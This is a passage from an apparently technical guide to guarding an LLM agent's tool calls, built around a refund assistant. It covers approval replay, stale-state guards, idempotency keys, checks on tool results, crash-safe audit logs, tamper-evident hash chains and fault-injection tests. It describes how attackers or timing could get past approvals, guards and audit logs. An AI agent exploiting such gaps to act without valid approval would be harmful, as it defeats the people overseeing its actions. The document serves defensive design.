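An unchanged call can still run twice on one approval. In five of the cases in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an approval worked again after somebody restored an earlier state of the run. The frameworks recorded that the approval was used but kept this record in the state that the rollback replaced. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore recommends keeping approvals and their use counts in a durable store outside the prompt, where a rollback doesn't change them.

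A failed call should also use up its approval. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules, has permits that cover one exact call and can't be reused, even if the tool reports an error. A refund may have gone through despite the error, so a permit that became valid again could allow a second one. The drawback is that a reviewer may have to approve the same refund again after a harmless failure.

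Single-use approvals don't prevent every repeat. Suppose a reviewer approves the refund and the application crashes after the payment. The agent starts over, requests the refund again, and a second reviewer approves it. Each approval is valid and used only once, but the customer receives two refunds totaling $80. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this "semantic replay". In their tests, preventing it required a record of what the user had authorized that persisted even when the system issued new approval codes, and a receiving service that recognizes duplicates.

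For repeats, AGATE adds a second record that groups calls by target. A request for $41 on order 1182 has a different digest from the $40 request but the same target, so a gateway with such a record would require another approval.

### When nobody is there to approve

Suppose the refund needs a reviewer's approval and the customer asks for it at two in the morning. A fail-closed gateway doesn't issue the refund while the call is pending, because the call has no "allow". But nobody has denied it, and the shop may well owe her the money.

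The gateway should save the pending call and end the turn with a fixed answer, such as "A colleague will decide by noon." It shouldn't return an ordinary error, because the model might then create a second pending call. The model can still answer questions that don't depend on the refund.

The request and the approval need separate time limits. The request might wait until noon, while the approval, once given, might last only 15 minutes because the facts behind it can change. If nobody answers by noon, the gateway should pass the case to a supervisor and record it as unanswered, not denied. It should never treat silence as consent, because an attacker could then gain approval by sending a request when no reviewer is available.

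AGATE also lets operators approve some calls in advance, with limits on the amount per call, the total amount and the number of uses, and with an expiry date. For example, a shop could allow refunds of up to $50 each and $500 in total per night. If AGATE can't determine a call's amount, the advance approval doesn't cover the call.

This also leaves fewer requests for people to read. *Approve What, Exactly?* showed that a single model turn could produce 20 pending requests in each of five frameworks that can pause for approval. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer would spend ten minutes on one turn and might start approving requests without reading them.

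### When the order changes in the meantime

While approval is pending, a colleague may refund order 1182 by phone. The call has not changed, so the digests match and the gateway would pay another $40. The gateway therefore has to check the order again when it makes the payment.

One option is to reject the refund if anything in the order's record has changed since the assistant read it. This is easy to check because databases often give each record a version number that increases with every change. But the check would also reject the refund after a colleague adds a note that the customer has sent a photo, which is no reason to refuse it.

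Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much such needless blocking costs. They used 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting a role. For each operation, they created changes that made it unsafe and changes that didn't matter. In the main test on PostgreSQL, a common database, a second program made its change at the worst moment, between a guard's check and its write if there was a gap. Each guard handled 3,520 calls:

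| Guard | The write goes ahead if | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check | The conditions held a moment earlier | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global | Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Version | This record hasn't changed | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Condition | The facts that matter still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

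The safe outcomes include cases where the other program had already produced the right result. Among the 1,600 harmless changes per guard, the global guard blocked every call, the version guard blocked 80% and the condition guard blocked none. The condition guard did better because it checks only the facts the decision depends on, in the same database statement as the write.

The separate check was no better than having no guard when the test always made the change between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes with the separate check were unsafe, compared with up to 66.0% of unguarded writes. Checking just before a write is therefore useful even if the tool offers nothing better, but an attacker who can choose when to make the change may get past the check.

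These rates don't predict how often a real system will fail, because the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes. They also developed the guards and the program that scored them for the same set of tasks.

The condition guard also depends on a complete list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested it with five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and it missed all five. The version guard caught three, because those changes increased the record's version number. The other two were in different tables, so none of the three guards that compare state caught them. For the refund, such a danger might be a payment dispute that the shop stores in a separate table.

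Checking the other table isn't always enough. In one test, the guard had to confirm that no other record referred to a file before deleting it. The extra check missed a reference that another program was adding at the same time. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock before they checked. The lock raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 ms.

The gateway should also record the version number itself instead of asking the model for it. When the guard used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been given. If that wrong number matched the record's new version, the guard allowed the write. When the guard used numbers that the software had recorded, the same test produced no unsafe writes.

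The explanation an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. In a test where no retry was safe, agents retried in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 5.2% when they learned that a condition had failed and saw the current data, and 1.6% when the message specified the condition and the value. The gateway should therefore tell the model "order 1182 already has a refund" rather than "conflict".

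### Reserving the refund before paying it

The condition guard works well when the check and the change happen in one database, but a refund usually involves two systems, the shop's order database and an outside payment service. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, with the authorization check in one system and the write in another. When somebody withdrew the authorization after the check but before the write, the write still went ahead, which made 9.1% of all writes in that test unsafe.

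The gateway can narrow this gap by reserving the refund first:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refund_status = 'pending', refund_key = 'refund-1182-1'
WHERE id = 1182
  AND customer_id = 77
  AND refund_status = 'none'
  AND paid_cents >= 4000
```

If the update changes one row, the gateway calls the payment service. If it changes none, at least one condition has failed and the gateway stops. A colleague who tries to refund the order a second later finds it "pending". This protects the order only if every route to a refund uses the same field. A colleague who issues a refund directly through the payment service's website bypasses this protection.

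### When the refund service doesn't answer

Suppose the gateway sends the refund request and it times out. The service may never have received the request, or it may have paid the $40 and lost the connection before replying. The gateway gets the same timeout either way, but a retry is necessary in the first case and pays twice in the second. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that a better model can't solve this problem, because reasoning can't recover information that the tool didn't provide.

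The tool can help by revealing what happened or by making a retry safe in both cases. An **idempotency key** makes the retry safe. It is an identifier that the gateway sends with the refund, here "refund-1182-1". The service stores it with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying. A status query reveals what happened. With both, the gateway can recover as follows:

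1. It leaves the order "pending" and records the outcome as unknown. It tells the model neither that the refund succeeded nor that it failed.
2. It asks the service for the refund with the key "refund-1182-1".
3. If the service reports a payment, the gateway marks the order as refunded and tells the model.
4. If the service has no such refund, the gateway sends the same call again with the same key. The first request may still be on its way, so a new key could cause a second payment.
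5. If the service still doesn't answer, the gateway passes the case to a person. The assistant tells the customer that the shop is checking her refund.

Every attempt at the same refund must use the same key. If the gateway derived the key from the approval's digest, a new approval with a new expiry time would produce a new key, and the service would pay again. A second legitimate refund on the same order, such as one for another damaged item, needs its own key. The gateway must also account for how long the service stores keys, because a retry after that time counts as a new refund.

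If the service supports status queries but not keys, the gateway can't safely retry after a query returns "not found". It should wait and query again, and then involve a person.

Wang tested such features by changing only the tool's interface and keeping the task, the failure and the model the same. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the tool completed an action but its reply was lost. Interfaces that explicitly handled repeated actions reduced the rate of duplicates by 56.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). In another test, the data or the agent's permission changed before the action. Stronger safeguards reduced unsafe actions by 50.0 percentage points.

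In a repeat of the test using SQLite, a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, and the stronger ones produced none. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited less from the protection against duplicates than the other two models. Wang caused the failures deliberately, so the results show how much the features help after a lost reply, not how often replies get lost.

### Checking the result before the model reads it

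A tool's result may be wrong, in addition to leaking data or misleading the model. A tool can ignore part of a request and still return a success code and a plausible answer.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found at least one such fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs. Some ignored a misspelled filter and returned a count for the whole collection, in one case 691 times too high. Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the software around the model and checks results against rules that any correct API must satisfy.

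For example, suppose a customer has 12 orders and the assistant uses a tool to count how many arrived damaged. The tool ignores the word "damaged" and returns 12. SilentGuard then uses the tool to count the orders that did not arrive damaged, and to count all the orders. The first two numbers should add up to the third. Because the tool ignores the condition both times, they add up to 24 instead of 12, and SilentGuard detects the error.

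If a result fails such an exact rule twice, SilentGuard withholds it. Some rules come only from patterns in earlier results and may be wrong themselves, so a failure there leads only to a warning. Dip and colleagues tested several responses to faulty counts with seven open models:

| Response to a faulty result | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn the model and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
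| Withhold the result | 1.7% |

A warning alone barely helped because most models reported the suspicious number anyway. When models were allowed to say that they didn't know, some stopped giving wrong answers, but others still gave them 59% of the time. Withholding the result worked for every model, and accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%. On three versions of GPT-5.6, withholding reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

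With SilentGuard, however, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly said that they couldn't determine the number. The rules also miss some faults. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues designed after finishing the system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. For a refund, "I can't tell" is still much better than a decision based on somebody else's orders, because the gateway can then pass the case to a person.

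Sending every call twice and using the second answer is no substitute. In the same tests, this left 74.4% of answers wrong, because the faults were still there on the second call, and it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

For a payment, the gateway should instead read the refund back after the tool reports success and compare the order, amount and key. Dip and colleagues list a check of this kind but didn't test it. Wang tested whether checking the final state helps agents report it correctly, and found that incorrect claims fell by 27.8 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no gain because it already avoided such claims without the check.

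If the refund service reports success but has no record of the $40, the gateway should treat the outcome as unknown and follow the same steps as after a timeout.

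## Audit records that survive exceptions and crashes

To find out what happened to a refund after a lost reply, the gateway has to know that it sent the request in the first place. Many programs write to their log only after the work is done:

```
pay_refund(call)
log("refund paid")
```

If the process dies between the two lines, the customer has her $40 and the log contains nothing about it. After the restart, the gateway has no record that would trigger a check of this refund with the payment service, and an auditor who reads the log will conclude that the refund never happened. If the lines are swapped, a crash can leave the entry "refund paid" for a payment that never went out.

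The gateway needs to write one record before it makes a payment and another after the payment succeeds, because the first record can't include the outcome.

### Writing the intention down first

Databases use write-ahead logging. Before changing a table, a database writes a description of the change to a log and waits until that description is safely stored. After a crash, it reads the log, completes the transactions that had committed and reverses the others.

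A gateway can use the same order by storing an intent record, performing the action, and then storing a terminal record, which closes the intent with the outcome. Recovery has to be different, though. A database holds both the log and the tables, so it can repeat or reverse a change by itself. The $40 is in another company's system, and repeating the payment could send another $40, so the gateway can only use the log to identify which payments to investigate.

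To support such an investigation, the intent record should contain the tool, the digest of the normalised call, the caller, the policy version, the time and the refund's idempotency key. Without the key, the gateway can't safely retry the refund after a restart.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, requires each audit record to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source, who was involved and the outcome. An intent record is written before there is an outcome, so it has to be read together with the outcome record to meet the last requirement.

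Whether a record is safely stored depends on which failure it has to survive. When a program writes to a file, the text may wait in the program's own memory and then in the operating system's. A forced kill of the program loses only the text still in the program's memory, while a power cut loses the text in both. To protect a record against a power cut, the program has to ask the operating system to flush it to disk and wait for confirmation, after which the record is durable. Surviving the loss of the disk takes a copy on another machine.

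The gateway writes an intent record before each admission and each commit point. The refund turn has two admissions and five commit points, so it produces seven intent records and seven terminal records. Nothing irreversible has happened before admission, but the record is still needed because it may be the only trace of a message that crashes the gateway during parsing. Without it, an attacker could keep sending the same message and the operator would have nothing to search for.

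The refund needs both an intent record and a reservation that marks order 1182 as "pending". If the audit log is in the shop's own database, one transaction can store both. Otherwise the intent record should come first, because if the reservation came first, a crash between the two writes would leave the order stuck at "pending" with nothing in the log to explain it.

### What the code looks like

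One function can wrap every action that needs a pair of records:

```
def recorded(action, turn, step):
    intent = audit.write_durably("intent", action, turn.facts())
    status, errors = "unknown outcome", []
    try:
        result = step(turn)
        status = "completed"
        return result
    except BaseException as exc:
        status = classify(turn.stage, exc)
        errors = exception_types(exc)
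        raise
    finally:
        close(intent, status, turn.stage, errors,
              turn.policy_version)
```

The gateway uses it once around the whole request and again around each commitment:

```
def handle(turn):
    turn.stage = "admission"
    admit(turn)                  # also sets turn.policy_version
    turn.stage = "prompt inspection"
    inspect_prompt(turn)
    turn.stage = "sending prompt"
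    recorded("send prompt", turn, send_prompt)
    # the same for each release of text
    turn.stage = "call inspection"
    inspect_call(turn)
    turn.stage = "paying refund"
    recorded("pay refund", turn, pay_refund)

recorded("request", turn, handle)
```

The status starts as "unknown outcome", and only a normal return changes it to "completed". This is the same safe default as `cleared = False` in the fail-closed refund code. If `classify` crashes, the terminal record still has an accurate status.

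When an inspection fails, the handler records the stage, the exception types and the policy version, and then `raise` passes the exception on. Without `raise`, `handle` would continue as if the check had allowed the call.

The `finally` block runs once, whether the step returns or raises an exception, so each intent gets one terminal record from this process. A recovery program might also try to close the same intent, so the log should accept only one terminal record per intent. If someone later learns that a refund recorded as unknown did go through, the finding goes in a new entry that refers to the old one. Overwriting the terminal record would hide that the outcome was once unknown.

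If a check denies the refund call, `inspect_call` raises an exception before the refund's intent record exists, so only the request's intent is open. Its terminal record gives the stage as "call inspection". If the payment fails, a single exception passes through both wrappers and closes both intents.

### Exceptions that a normal handler misses

The handler catches `BaseException`, while most Python code catches `Exception`. According to Python's *Built-in Exceptions*, every exception derives from `BaseException`, but a few don't derive from `Exception`. Two of those few occur routinely in a gateway.

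An audit handler that catches only `Exception` writes nothing when a task is cancelled. If a customer closes the page while the assistant is answering, the web server may cancel the task serving her, and Python then raises `CancelledError` inside that task, wherever it was waiting. Before version 3.8, `CancelledError` was a subclass of `Exception`. A developer on the Python bug tracker reported that code that caught every exception to log it and retry later also caught cancellations, so some tasks couldn't be cancelled. According to *Exceptions*, a page in Python's asyncio documentation, `CancelledError` is now a subclass of `BaseException` instead, and code that catches it must re-raise it in almost all situations.

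The other is `GeneratorExit`. Python programs often produce a stream with a generator, a function that returns one piece and pauses until the caller requests the next. If the server closes the generator halfway through a reply, Python raises `GeneratorExit` at the point where the function paused. Real Python's *GeneratorExit* explains that this also happens when Python deletes a paused generator that nothing uses any more. In that case, the terminal record may show a time well after the customer left. The handler also can't send her a final error message, because a closing generator isn't allowed to return another piece.

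If the server closes a generator before asking for the first piece, none of the generator's code runs, including its `finally` block. If the gateway wrote the intent record outside the generator and relies on the generator to write the terminal record, the intent stays open. Writing both records inside the generator avoids this.

`KeyboardInterrupt` and `SystemExit` also bypass `except Exception`. `sys.exit()` raises `SystemExit` so that `finally` blocks can run before the program ends, whereas `os._exit()` ends it immediately, skipping those blocks.

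A forced kill, such as the Linux command `kill -9`, or a power cut stops a process without running any more of its code, so no handler can write a record and only records already stored remain. The ordinary stop signal, SIGTERM, also ends a Python program without running its `finally` blocks unless the program or its web server has installed a handler for it.

Kubernetes keeps an audit log with a similar structure. It generates a "RequestReceived" event as soon as its audit handler gets a request, before passing it on. "ResponseComplete" marks the end of the response, and long-running requests also have a "ResponseStarted" event for the first piece of a streamed reply. A fourth stage, "Panic", covers crashes that the program can still detect, like the `except` block above. Neither can record a power loss, so if the server loses power, the log ends with "RequestReceived".

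### Four moments when the process can die

Suppose the process dies around step 8, the $40 payment:

| The process dies | The log contains | Has the money moved? | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent is durable | Nothing about the refund | No | Nothing |
| After that, but before the gateway sends the call | An intent | No | Writes "unknown outcome" and asks the payment service |
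| After the payment, but before the terminal record is durable | An intent | Yes | Writes "unknown outcome" and asks the payment service |
| After the terminal record is durable | An intent and "completed" | Yes | Tells the customer, if nobody has |

The second and third crashes leave the same log, so recovery must write "unknown outcome" for both. Writing "failed" could lead to a second payment, and writing "completed" could leave the customer without her money.

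Adding a "sent" record wouldn't solve this. The process can die after sending the call but before storing the record. Even if the record is stored, the payment service may not have received the call.

The first row is true only if the gateway waits for the intent to become durable before sending the refund. Otherwise, it can lose both the record and the $40 in a crash.

Before recovery closes an intent, it must check that no running process is still working on it. If several gateway processes share a log, an intent that has been open for 30 seconds may belong to a slow payment in a healthy process. Each process can label its intents with an identifier that changes at every restart, so that recovery can skip the intents of running processes.

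For the other commitments, an unknown outcome often needs no investigation because one assumption is clearly safer. If the gateway can't tell whether a prompt reached the provider, it should treat any card number in it as disclosed. If it can't tell whether the customer saw a paragraph, it should assume she read it. It can repeat a lookup whose outcome is unknown.

### Five ways to fail

A terminal record that says only "error" would hide most of what the operator needs to know. At least five failures deserve their own status:

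| Status | Example | Has the money moved? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied by policy | A check returns "deny" for a $4,000 refund | No | Give the customer a reason |
| Check failed | The checking service times out | No | Retry the check and repair the service |
| Cancelled | The customer closes the page before the gateway sends the refund | No | None |
| Provider error | The payment service clearly rejects the request | No | Depends on the error |
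| Unknown outcome | The connection breaks after the gateway sends the refund | Perhaps | Ask the payment service |

The exception's type isn't enough to choose among them, so `classify` also receives the stage. A timeout means "check failed" during an inspection but "unknown outcome" during the payment. A cancellation counts as "cancelled" only if it arrives before the gateway sends the refund. After that, cancelling the task stops the gateway from waiting for the reply but doesn't undo a request that has already reached the payment service. Even an HTTP 500 (a general server error) from that service should count as unknown, since the server may have crashed after it paid.

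Mixing up the first two statuses can hide an outage. In the earlier calculation, about 0.6% of turns fail because a check returns no verdict. If checks also deny 0.2% of turns and the log counts both as denials, three quarters of the logged denials are failures of the checking services. An operator might then look for an attack instead of repairing the services.

nr-llm, the TYPO3 extension with five verdicts, had the reverse problem. Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026) describes what happened in its tool playground, where a model can call tools in a loop. The playground had its own handlers for tool approvals and exceeded budgets, but none for the errors that "deny" and "require approval" raise. They ended up in the general handler, which returned HTTP 500 and recorded the run as a crash. A guardrail that was working correctly therefore looked like a broken server.

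The playground now catches both verdicts first. For either one, it returns HTTP 200 with `success` set to false, a status of `guardrail_blocked` or `guardrail_approval_required`, the guardrail and the reason. A program that checks only the HTTP code will mistake a blocked run for a successful one, so it has to check the other fields too.

Netresearch fixed the response before it fixed the audit record. Until a later change, ADR-092, its software still stored these runs in a form indistinguishable from a crash. Someone who tested the first fix only in the playground would have thought the problem was gone.

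Approval is also incomplete, so "approval required" currently works much like a denial. The exception includes the guardrail and its reason but not the flagged reply, so the playground can't release the reply if a reviewer approves it.

Streamed replies in nr-llm had no audit at all, because they don't pass through the guardrail pipeline. The same record added a check at the end of the stream, which logs a warning for any verdict other than "allow". The customer already has the text by then, so Netresearch calls this an audit and not enforcement. It has three gaps:

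- The check runs only if the stream finishes successfully. If the model reveals a password and the customer closes the page, there is no entry.
- It covers only the first 50,000 bytes. Netresearch argues that a model repeats a secret close to where it received it. That seems reasonable for most replies, but nothing prevents a model from repeating one at the end of a long answer.
- A broken guardrail doesn't turn a delivered stream into an error. This is sensible, since the error would come too late to protect anyone. But if the log contains only warnings, the lack of a warning could mean a clean reply, an interrupted stream or a broken check.

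A terminal record for every stream, including the clean ones, would remove that last ambiguity.

### When the repair fails too

*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that fail and then fail again while trying to undo what they did. Its example is software that upgrades the skills of a robot arm. The pipeline puts a new version into use, watches it for a short time and then records the upgrade as successful. If the monitoring code crashes in between, a simple pipeline writes "failed" to its log while the robot keeps running the new version.

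The rule is to undo the change first and write the terminal record last. If the undo works, the record is marked ROLLED_BACK. If the undo also raises an exception, the record is marked FAILED and includes both exceptions. An operator needs both because the first shows why the upgrade stopped and the second shows why the wrong version is still running.

Qin and colleagues injected crashes at 12 points, 50 times each, into this pipeline and into a copy that skips the undo. The log agreed with the running version in all 600 trials with the undo and in 200 without it. The paper acknowledges that much of this difference follows from the test's design, because a pipeline that never undoes a change leaves it in place. A more informative result is that all 600 trials with the undo reached a proper final state, including the 200 in which the undo itself crashed. The median time was 63 ms with the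 undo and 60 ms without it.

One of the injected faults is a `CancelledError` during the undo, but the printed code catches only `Exception`, which has not included `CancelledError` since Python 3.8. The paper still reports success in all 50 trials of that fault, so the tested code probably differs from the printed version. Anyone who copies the printed version would need to change that line to catch the error.

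The rule applies only partly to refunds. Qin and colleagues treat the log as the authority and force the running version to match it. For a payment, the payment service's record is the authority, and the gateway's log has to match it. The gateway also can't undo a payment by restoring an old value. But it should still write the terminal record last, when the most information is available, and it should keep every exception. Suppose the payment times out and the status query that follows also fails. Python automatically links the second exception to the first, and `exception_types` can follow the link. A handler that looks only at the latest exception would record the failed query but not the timeout that made the query necessary.

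This design doesn't cover a forced kill, because the undo runs in an exception handler. If the process dies between the undo and the terminal record, somebody has to compare the log with the robot by hand. Qin and colleagues say the missing layer is a write-ahead journal on disk. The intent record serves that purpose for the refund.

### When the log itself fails

Writing an audit record can fail because a disk is full or a log server is down. In Python, a full disk raises an `OSError`, but the standard `logging` module deliberately catches errors that occur while it writes an entry, without passing them to the caller, so that a logging problem doesn't stop the application. This works well for debugging messages, but it would make the pipeline fail open when an intent record can't be written, so the audit log needs its own function that reports a failed write.

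The code above writes the intent record before the `try` block. If that write fails, the exception stops `recorded` before the payment, and the customer has to wait for her $40 until the log works again.

A failed terminal record needs different treatment, because the money has already gone:

```
def close(intent, *outcome):
    try:
        audit.write("terminal", intent, *outcome)
    except Exception:
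        stop_admission()
        raise_alarm(intent)
```

The gateway returns the true result, stops accepting new requests and raises an alert. The function doesn't pass the error on, because the assistant might then request a second refund. The open intent remains in the log, and recovery can resolve it later.

NIST's control AU-5 covers failures in audit logging. It requires the organization to alert chosen staff within a set time and to take any further actions it has decided on. NIST's examples of these actions include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records, and no longer generating records. The organization may also decide to do nothing after the alert, so a gateway can comply with the basic control and still make refunds without logging them.

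Optional additions to AU-5 are stricter. One requires the system to reject or delay network traffic that would exceed the log's capacity. Another requires it to shut down fully or partly, or switch to a reduced mode, unless a second log is available. A third requires that second log, which may record less than the main one.

The reduced mode suits the refund assistant. While the main log is down, the assistant can answer questions about opening hours and record them in a simple local file, but it issues no refunds. Refusing every request would protect the audit trail better, but customers would get much worse service.

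Overwriting old records is dangerous when an attacker can influence how fast the log grows. Suppose the log has room for 10 million records and each turn writes 14. An attacker could push out the records of a fraudulent refund with about 714,000 harmless turns, which would take about two hours at 100 turns a second.

Refusing requests when the log is full, by contrast, lets an attacker stop the service by filling the disk. Rate limits slow both attacks. NIST also has an option for a warning when the log reaches a chosen share of its capacity. The gateway can also stop accepting new intents while some space is left, so that it can still close the open ones.

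### The price of waiting for the disk

The gateway waits for each intent record to become durable. If each wait takes 2 ms, the seven intents in the refund turn add 14 ms, which a customer won't notice when the model takes 600 ms to produce its first words.

The number of writes is a bigger problem than the delay. If the disk handles one durable write at a time, it manages 500 a second, enough for the intents of about 71 turns. A busy gateway can batch the intents of many customers and start one write every 5 ms. At 1,000 turns a second, each batch contains about 35 intents. An intent waits at most 7 ms, so a turn takes at most 49 ms longer. Each action still waits until the batch containing its intent is durable.

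The gateway can add terminal records to the next batch and continue without waiting for them to be written. If a crash loses one, recovery finds an open intent and has to query the payment service, but the loss doesn't put anything false in the log.

Writing a separate intent for each piece of a streamed reply would add a lot of overhead, so the gateway can write one intent for the whole reply and put the number of released characters in the terminal record. After a crash, it has to assume that the customer saw everything the model had written. If that is too imprecise, for instance because the assistant discusses medical records, the gateway can write an intent for each paragraph it releases.

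### Why a trace is not an audit log

Many companies already trace their model calls with monitoring tools, but those traces can miss operations that a crash interrupts, which makes them unreliable as an audit record. A trace consists of spans, each of which covers one operation from start to end. Tracing software usually puts a span in a memory queue when it ends and exports it from there. Traces therefore have the same flaw as a log line written only after success. If the process dies during the payment, the span never ends and the monitoring tool never receives it.

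Companies also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A 1% sample is fine for measuring how long refunds take, but if a customer disputes a particular refund, there is a 99% chance that its trace is missing. When the export queue is full, tracing software commonly drops spans and lets the application continue, so it fails open.

Traces are still useful for finding out why a turn was slow or which text the model saw. If the intent record includes the trace's ID, an investigator can go from one to the other when both exist.

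### Detecting changes to the log

An employee who made a fraudulent refund might want to alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this harder. Each record is stored with a digest that covers both the record and the previous digest:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Son's kernel gateway for tool calls chains its audit records, so each record's digest depends on the one before it. If somebody changes record 600 in a log of 1,000, its digest no longer matches. Correcting that digest makes the digest of record 601 wrong, and the same happens with each later record. Aegis, the firewall that scans tool calls, signs its records.

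Verifying the chain can't detect records missing from its end. If somebody deletes records 991 to 1,000, the first 990 still form a valid chain. The latest records are also the ones that someone hiding a recent fraud would want to delete. Somebody with full access to the log can even change record 600 and recompute every digest after it.

Both attacks fail if the latest digest and the number of records are also kept somewhere the attacker can't reach. The gateway could send them to a separate system once a minute. If that system has a count of 1,000 and the log has 990 records, ten are missing. An attacker who acts quickly could still remove records written since the last count and digest were sent, up to a minute's worth. NIST lists similar protections, including storage on a physically different system, write-once media, signed hashes, and approval by two people for any deletion.

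A crash can also cut off the end of a log, because the last terminal records may not have reached the disk. If the checkpoint counts only durable records, it helps to distinguish a crash from deletion. A crash can't remove durable records, so if any are missing, either the disk has failed or somebody has deleted them.

The shop has to compare its log with the payment service's own list to check that the gateway recorded every refund, because no chain can show this. A payment on that list with no intent record in the log means that some route to the refund tool bypasses the gateway.

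### Keeping secrets out of the records

An exception often contains the data that caused it. If Python can't decode a customer's message, for example, the `object` attribute of the resulting `UnicodeError` holds the whole input. A handler that saves every detail of the exception therefore copies the message into the audit log, including any card number, even if the pipeline masks card numbers everywhere else.

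For this reason, the code above stores only the exception types. The robot pipeline stores the full text of both exceptions, which helps with debugging and does little harm when the text concerns software versions. A gateway that handles customers' messages should keep full error texts in a separate store, with fewer readers and a short retention period. The Python statement `raise ... from None` isn't enough to keep the original error out of logs, because it removes the error from the normal display but leaves it attached to the new exception, where a logging tool may find it.

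NIST warns that audit trails can reveal personal information, especially if they record inputs, and suggests limiting such information to what a privacy assessment has identified. This advice matters more for a log that nobody can change, because if a customer asks the shop to delete her data, the shop can't remove her message from a hash chain without breaking it.

Storing a digest in place of the text protects long messages better than short ones. For example, receipts and card lists often reveal the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number. Six digits remain, and the checksum reduces the possibilities to 100,000. A computer can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and find the match. A digest that also depends on a secret key prevents this search as long as the key stays out of the log.

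### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. This requirement was meant to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July that the amendments are in force. The requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

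The refund assistant is probably not covered. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the first group, and a $40 refund for a damaged parcel resembles none of them. A similar assistant that decides who receives a public benefit may well be covered.

Article 12, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs to record events that help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, to monitor the system after its release and to supervise its operation. The paragraphs that set out these purposes don't mention intent records or what should happen when the log fails. But a log that loses its entries whenever the process crashes would be a poor tool for identifying risky situations, since the crash may be one of them.

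## Testing that the pipeline stops when it should

As long as every check returns a result and the disk has space, a fail-open pipeline behaves like a fail-closed one. Both issue the $40 refund and block the $4,000 one. A developer has to break something on purpose to find out which kind the shop is running.

### Four properties to test

Each property below is a claim about every run of the pipeline, so tests can disprove it with a single counterexample but can never prove it.

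| Property | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No effect happens without an earlier, durable "allow" | The payment service receives a refund while the log has no durable "allow" for it |
| After a required check fails, nothing it had to clear goes out | The customer or a tool receives content that the check hadn't cleared |
| Every intent record gets exactly one terminal record, with the status "unknown outcome" if necessary | After recovery has finished, an intent has no terminal record, or has two |
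| No route leads around the checks | A refund arrives while the gateway is down |

To test the first property, a developer can write a fake payment service that searches the log for the refund's record as soon as a call arrives. This is more reliable than comparing timestamps afterwards, because the clocks of two machines can differ by more than the few milliseconds between the record and the payment. The gateway can store the verdict in the refund's intent record, so that one durable write saves both. A record can appear in the file before it's durable, so the test also has to cut the power to a test machine and check that the record is still in the log after the restart.

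Stopping the gateway reveals programs that call the payment service directly, but not requests that pass through the gateway and skip a check. Envoy's *External Authorization* warns of one such case. Envoy selects a route for each request, and the route determines whether the request needs authorization. If a later step clears the route, Envoy selects one again, and a request that skipped authorization on its first route may reach an endpoint that requires it.

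The tests also have to confirm that the refund goes through when everything works, and again after a fault has ended, because a pipeline that refuses everything would never make an unapproved payment. Recovery can fail when a check blocks its own repair. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that requires a label its own server lacks. Nobody notices until a machine fails and the server has to move, and the webhook then blocks the replacement. The refund gateway would have a similar problem if its checking service called a language model through the same gateway, because each check would need another check first.

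### A grid of faults

The tests form a grid of stages and faults. The commitment stage is split into releasing text and paying money because the two fail differently.

| Stage | What the test breaks | What must not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The key lookup or the quota store | The gateway processes the request |
| Inspection | A check on the prompt | The provider receives the prompt |
| Stream release | A check on the reply | The customer receives unchecked text |
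| Tool execution | The approval store or the payment service | The refund goes out without a valid approval, or goes out twice |
| Record | The audit log | An action starts without a durable intent record |

Each stage meets five faults: a timeout, an exception, a malformed verdict, a killed process and a full disk. That makes 25 combinations. For the refund, the row for tool execution looks like this:

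| Fault | Before the gateway sends the refund | After the gateway sends the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No payment, status "check failed" | Status "unknown outcome", then a query with the same key |
| Exception | No payment, status "check failed" | Status "unknown outcome", then a query with the same key |
| Malformed verdict | The approval store returns an empty reply: no payment, status "check failed" | The payment service returns an empty reply: status "unknown outcome", then a query with the same key |
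| Killed process | No payment until recovery has examined the log and, if it finds an open intent, asked the payment service | Recovery writes "unknown outcome" and asks the payment service |
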